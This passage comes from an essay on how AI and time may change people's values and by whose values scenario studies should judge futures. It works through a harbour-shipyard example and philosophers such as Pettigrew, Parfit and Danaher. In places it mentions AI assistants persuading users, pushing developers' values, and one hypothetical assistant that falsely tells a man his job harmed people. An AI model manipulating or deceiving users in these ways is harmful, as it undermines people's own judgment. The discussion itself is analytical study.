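People can change their opinion about a policy without changing their values. Someone who cares about clean rivers may turn against a farm subsidy after reading that it leads to more fertiliser use. She has changed a factual belief, perhaps wrongly, but still values the same things. Since the AI in these experiments persuaded people mostly with factual claims, many of them probably changed their minds in this way. The donors, too, may always have cared about children and learned only what a pound could buy.

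One small experiment comes closer to measuring a change in values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 on a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average among 26 participants rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts that participants hadn't debated stayed about the same.

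The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but their comparison acts are a weak check because they started near the middle. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish people was also inconsistent. A shift that lasted for years and spread to acts the chatbot had never mentioned would count as a change in how people apply a value, but two weeks and four acts are too few to show that.

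Longer studies of AI users have mostly measured outcomes other than changes in values. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people that measured loneliness, social isolation, emotional dependence and problematic use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) examines the social health and relationships of people who talked to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows Character.AI users for about a year and focuses on well-being, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned for the second survey.

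*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, includes a category for values called "value judgment distortion". It covers cases such as an AI confidently telling a user what she should care about instead of helping her work it out. Reviewing conversations this way can show how often such advice occurs, but not whether the user still follows it a year later.

To find out whether AI changes what people value, researchers would have to ask the same people about their priorities at least three times over several years, and randomly assign some of them to different assistants. Any differences would probably be hard to detect, since adults' convictions change so little. Until someone does this, we won't know whether AI's lasting effect on values is negligible, large or somewhere in between.

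### What should a scenario builder do?

Since nobody knows how strongly AI influences values, a scenario builder can treat the strength as an empirical assumption and vary it, as she would the speed of progress. The range should include zero and also small effects, which can be enough to change a decision. In the harbour town, 520 residents rank nature above jobs and 480 do the reverse, so if AI assistants persuaded 21 of the 520 to switch, the majority would rank jobs first.

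The direction matters as much as the strength, and the evidence doesn't settle it. The DeepMind researchers model assistants that pull people back towards their own past, whereas the persuasion experiments used AI that somebody had instructed to argue for a position. These would lead to very different futures:

| Direction of AI's influence | What happens to the positions | Who gains control over values |
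|---|---|---|
| Towards each user's past | They last longer than they otherwise would | Today's adults, at the expense of their later selves |
| Towards the developer's values | They become more alike | The companies that train the assistants |
| Towards whatever a campaign pays for | They follow the money, or splinter if many groups can afford it | Parties, firms and governments, perhaps also small charities |
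| Towards the user's own reflection | They change in ways nobody chose in advance | The users, if the assistant really is neutral |

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access wouldn't remove developers' power, because developers can still decide which positions their models will argue for. A scenario in which assistants are cheap and widely available therefore also needs to include who can change an assistant's instructions, and whether users can find out or switch to another assistant.

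In the AI example, AI could change what people value even in the futures with a halt. The models in the persuasion experiments were all in use by spring 2026, so a ban on AI that matches people at all tasks could leave many persuasive assistants in use. In the fast world under speed, the few companies that own most of the new wealth might also supply the assistants people consult about whether that distribution is fair.

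The builder could take the one or two futures that matter most to a decision and ask whether a different direction would reverse that decision, instead of combining all four directions with all eight futures.

Lock-in can happen without persuasion. Clarke and Whittlestone worried that a group with enough power could impose its values on people who still disagree, in which case a survey of opinion would find no change. Lock-in through persuasion is harder to notice, because people whom AI has talked out of wanting to reverse the main changes would still pass the AI example's test of human control. A scenario should therefore record separately whether people can change course and what has influenced whether they want to.

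## If values change, by whose values should a future be judged?

In the AI example, people in the fast world may be content in 2050 with a life that someone who put work first in 2027 would have called a failure. Which future a study ranks best can therefore depend on whose values it uses.

The harbour council's shipyard illustrates this with invented numbers. As before, keeping the yard scores 10 on jobs and 0 on nature, and moving it to a cleaner dock scores 7 on both, but now the council adds up the scores over two periods. Residents give jobs a weight of 0.9 and nature 0.1 in the first period, then jobs 0.4 and nature 0.6 in the second. The council can also keep the yard for now and move it in the second period, but moving late takes 4 points off the total.

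| Weights used | Keep throughout | Move at once | Keep, then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's, for both periods | 9 + 9 = **18** | 7 + 7 = 14 | 9 + 7 − 4 = 12 |
| Each period's own | 9 + 4 = 13 | 7 + 7 = **14** | 9 + 7 − 4 = 12 |
| The later ones, for both periods | 4 + 4 = 8 | 7 + 7 = **14** | 4 + 7 − 4 = 7 |

A councillor who judges by today's weights would keep the yard, while one who judges each period by its own weights would move it at once, though that option wins by only one point.

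### The people who decide

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) retells a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit that supports judging the future by present values. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel. Because he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he does ask, and Parfit thinks she should refuse.

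If Parfit is right, later values don't automatically overrule earlier ones, even when both belong to the same person. People who care about something usually want it to last, and they would hardly be committed to it if they planned to drop it as soon as their successors lost interest.

But a landowner who believed in serfdom could have bound his heirs in the same way. Danaher points out in *Axiological Futurism* that, for a very long time, most societies regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men. A planner in 1800 who shared that view would have counted the emancipation of either group as a loss. Anyone who judges 2050 only by the values of 2026 has to assume that people today are not making a similar mistake.

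Judging by present values can also lead people to buy things they won't want when they get them. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a pension scheme offers a man a trip to a theme park when he is ninety, for an extra £50 now. He would love the rides today but probably won't at ninety.

### The people who will live there

The theme park suggests that a future should suit the people who will live in it. They will know what it is like and bear most of the consequences. In the harbour, today's residents would give the yard 9 points in the second period, but the people living there then would give it 4.

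The difficulty is that people may come to like whatever they were left with. Elster's *Sour Grapes* discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only the fox's wishes matter, keeping the grapes from him does no harm. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. As Elster argues, if people's preferences could adapt without limit, people would be satisfied with whatever a government did, so their satisfaction couldn't help the government choose.

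Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, imagines a huge dam that ends the main bird migration routes over north-western Europe. People born afterwards might not miss the birds, because they would never have known the pleasure of seeing them. She doesn't think this would make the loss acceptable.

Not every change of mind is sour grapes, though. A Buddhist may train himself to want less, while the fox's wishes change without his noticing. Harbour residents who lose the shipyard might argue for years and conclude that nature matters more, or they might stop thinking about jobs they can't have. A survey would record the same weight of 0.4 in both cases, so a scenario has to describe how the new preference arose to tell them apart.

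Later approval may also fail to distinguish between two futures. Pettigrew describes a woman who has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Either way, she will love her child and be glad she had it. Her future gladness gives her no reason to conceive now, but her present preference for a healthy child is a good reason to wait. Similarly, a town choosing between its shipyard and a beach might end up glad of whichever it chose.

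### A mixture of both

Pettigrew's own answer is a weighted average. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of them all. In simplified notation, the value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × [α₁U₁(*s*) + α₂U₂(*s*) + …]

Here *s* is one way things could turn out, including what the person will value at each time. P is how likely she now thinks *s* is if she chooses *a*. Each U is how highly one of her selves rates that outcome, and each α is the weight she gives that self. The weights add to 1 and may differ between outcomes. The sum (Σ) covers all outcomes.

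She uses only her present beliefs, because all her selves want the truth and these beliefs are her best attempt at it. But her later selves could fairly complain if she used only her present values.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies this to two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child. Each gives the present self a weight of three quarters and the future self a quarter:

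| | Life without a child (rating stays the same) | Life as a parent, rated now | Life as a parent, rated later | Weighted average for parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 12 | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Second person | 120 | 128 | 12 | 99 |

The first person would rather remain childless but should adopt, since 38 is more than 12. The second prefers parenthood now and would still prefer it afterwards, but should remain childless because parenthood would make their whole life seem much worse. So if Pettigrew is right, pollsters in 2050 should ask people to rate the future they have, rather than ask whether they would swap it for another.

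For the harbour, let α be the weight on today's residents and 1 − α the weight on later ones. Keeping the yard throughout is then worth 18α + 8(1 − α), or 8 + 10α, while moving it at once is always worth 14. The council should keep the yard only if today's residents get more than 60% of the weight. (This assumes that a point means the same to both groups, which many economists and philosophers would dispute.)

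One danger of the mixture is that it gives strong approval a lot of influence. The first person in the table should adopt even if the future self has a weight of only a twentieth. With equal weights, changing one's values may be better than changing the world. Suppose a woman's past and present selves rate life in an oppressive society at 2, and all three of her selves would rate life in a reformed one at 6. If her future self could come to love the oppression and rate it at 18, the oppressive society would average 7.3, so the mixture implies that she should learn to love it. Pettigrew finds such conclusions unpalatable in many cases and "monstrous" in others.

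He avoids them by letting people give less weight to selves whose values are far from their present ones, and none to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. But slaveholders who followed this advice would have given very little weight to descendants who condemned slavery, so his proposal faces the main objection to judging the future by present values.

The advice is also harder to defend for a country than for a person. Pettigrew argues that people are less closely connected to later selves who share few of their values. But the residents of 2060 will mostly be different people from today's residents, and giving them less weight because they disagree with us looks like favouritism. A council could use the formula to work out what follows from a given set of weights, but it would still have to choose the weights.

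### What people would want if they thought it over

Another possibility is to judge a future by the values people would hold after careful reflection. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a test of this kind for "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as listing healthy food first on a menu. As Pettigrew explains, they ask whether the person nudged would approve afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no errors of reasoning.

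We could judge a whole future partly by asking whether people would keep their values if they knew the truth. This test could catch some problems that a survey of their contentment would miss. For example, a man may have stopped caring about work because an AI assistant falsely told him that his old job had harmed people. If he would care again once he knew the truth, his contentment counts for little. Some defenders of slavery might also have failed the test, since they relied on false claims about enslaved people.

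Nobody can give people unlimited time and perfect reasoning, so researchers would have to guess what people would conclude with them. Their guess would depend on what they regard as an error. Pettigrew imagines someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but cares little about his old age. On reflection, he would lose that indifference and pay more if it is a mistake, but keep it if it is a legitimate preference. People who disagree about how much the year 2100 should count in a climate scenario face the same problem on a larger scale.

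Reflection also has to start from some set of values. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul pointed out that if the government nudged someone into parenthood, that person would probably approve afterwards, however carefully they thought about it, because they would by then love the child. Similarly, people who have never seen migrating birds could reason perfectly and still not miss them.

### Leaving the choice to later people

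To avoid guessing what later generations will value, Doorn argues that people today should preserve the resources and choices those generations will need to live by their own values. Her main example is a proposal for two dams, one between France and England and the other between Scotland and Norway. They would protect more than 25 million people from the rising sea and gradually turn the North Sea into a freshwater lake.

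She combines two checks. The first uses adaptation pathways, which are sequences of flood measures drawn like metro maps. They can show whether people will have enough protection at every stage and which later measures each choice rules out. The second uses the Planetary Boundaries framework, a set of nine limits within which the earth's natural systems should remain stable, to show when protection against one risk does too much damage elsewhere. The dams would probably do badly on the first check because they rule out most other strategies. They might also do badly on the second because they would transform the ecosystem of a whole sea.

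Her approach is attractive when nobody knows what people will want, but it still requires some value judgments. Doorn herself asks whether all options are equally desirable and how many generations ahead the duty extends. A map drawn for flood protection also leaves out how the lake would affect fishing or recreation. The lake would take away some people's livelihoods and give others new ones, and counting the options wouldn't settle whether that exchange is fair.

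Danaher adds that an open future isn't worth having if every option in it involves immense suffering. Some options are also worth removing. The Russian count deliberately took one away from his older self, which gave the peasants many more. Governments that abolished slavery likewise took an option away from slaveholders, which gave enslaved people many more.

Doing nothing can also eliminate options. The sea will keep rising while a government waits, and by the time it decides, it may be too late for an orderly retreat from the coast.

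### Where could a study get its future values?

To judge a future by later values, researchers need some idea of what those values might be. Danaher proposes a field called "axiological futurism", the systematic study of how human values could change. (An axiology is an account of what is good or bad, and for whom.) He complains that in many studies of the future, technology changes greatly but values hardly change. He aims to map the possibilities, as scenario builders do, rather than predict which one will happen.

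Danaher includes changes in who counts morally, along with new values and new priorities. Changes in who counts can affect how a future is scored. If people in 2060 think that animals or machines count, they may want to add a column for those groups to a table that today's researchers filled in only for humans.

Danaher sketches three extreme societies. The first relies mainly on individual intelligence and values self-determination, the second relies on collective intelligence and values solidarity, and the third relies on artificial intelligence and values leisure and abundance. A future in which machines do all the work and everyone is comfortable would count as a success in the third society and probably as a failure in the first. Danaher admits that the model is too simple and that authors who work alone tend to have their own agendas, so he recommends that groups from several disciplines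 do this work.

He also separates the study of which values people could hold from the study of which they should hold, and scenario builders need to do the same. Scoring a future by the values of people who have learned to love oppression may be informative, but it gives nobody a reason to bring that future about.

### Scoring without settling the argument

A study can score each future by several standards and leave readers to choose between them. The Nature Outlook team did part of this when it assessed each scenario against the challenges of the other three. Researchers could add a standard for each set of values that people might plausibly hold later.

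In the harbour table, the plan to keep the yard now and move it later comes last in every row, so the council can reject it without deciding whose values count. It still has to choose between keeping the yard throughout and moving it at once. The researchers can report that the preferred plan changes when today's residents get 60% of the weight. Councillors may find it easier to say whether that weight should be above or below 60% than to agree on an exact figure.

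The researchers should also mark the steps that are hard to reverse, because the choice of standard matters more for them. Suppose a break clause in the lease reduces the deduction for a late move from 4 points to 1. Keeping the yard at first and moving it later then scores 15, both by today's weights and by each period's own. By today's weights, keeping it throughout is still best, with 18. By each period's own weights, the late move is now best, with 15 against 14 for moving at once. Councillors who use either standard can therefore vote to keep the yard for now. They disagree only about the second period, when the residents can decide for themselves.

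The clause doesn't satisfy everyone. A councillor who applies the later weights to both periods would still move the yard at once, because that scores 14 and moving it later scores only 10. The clause also can't reverse the loss of the birds if the yard poisons a breeding ground in the meantime.
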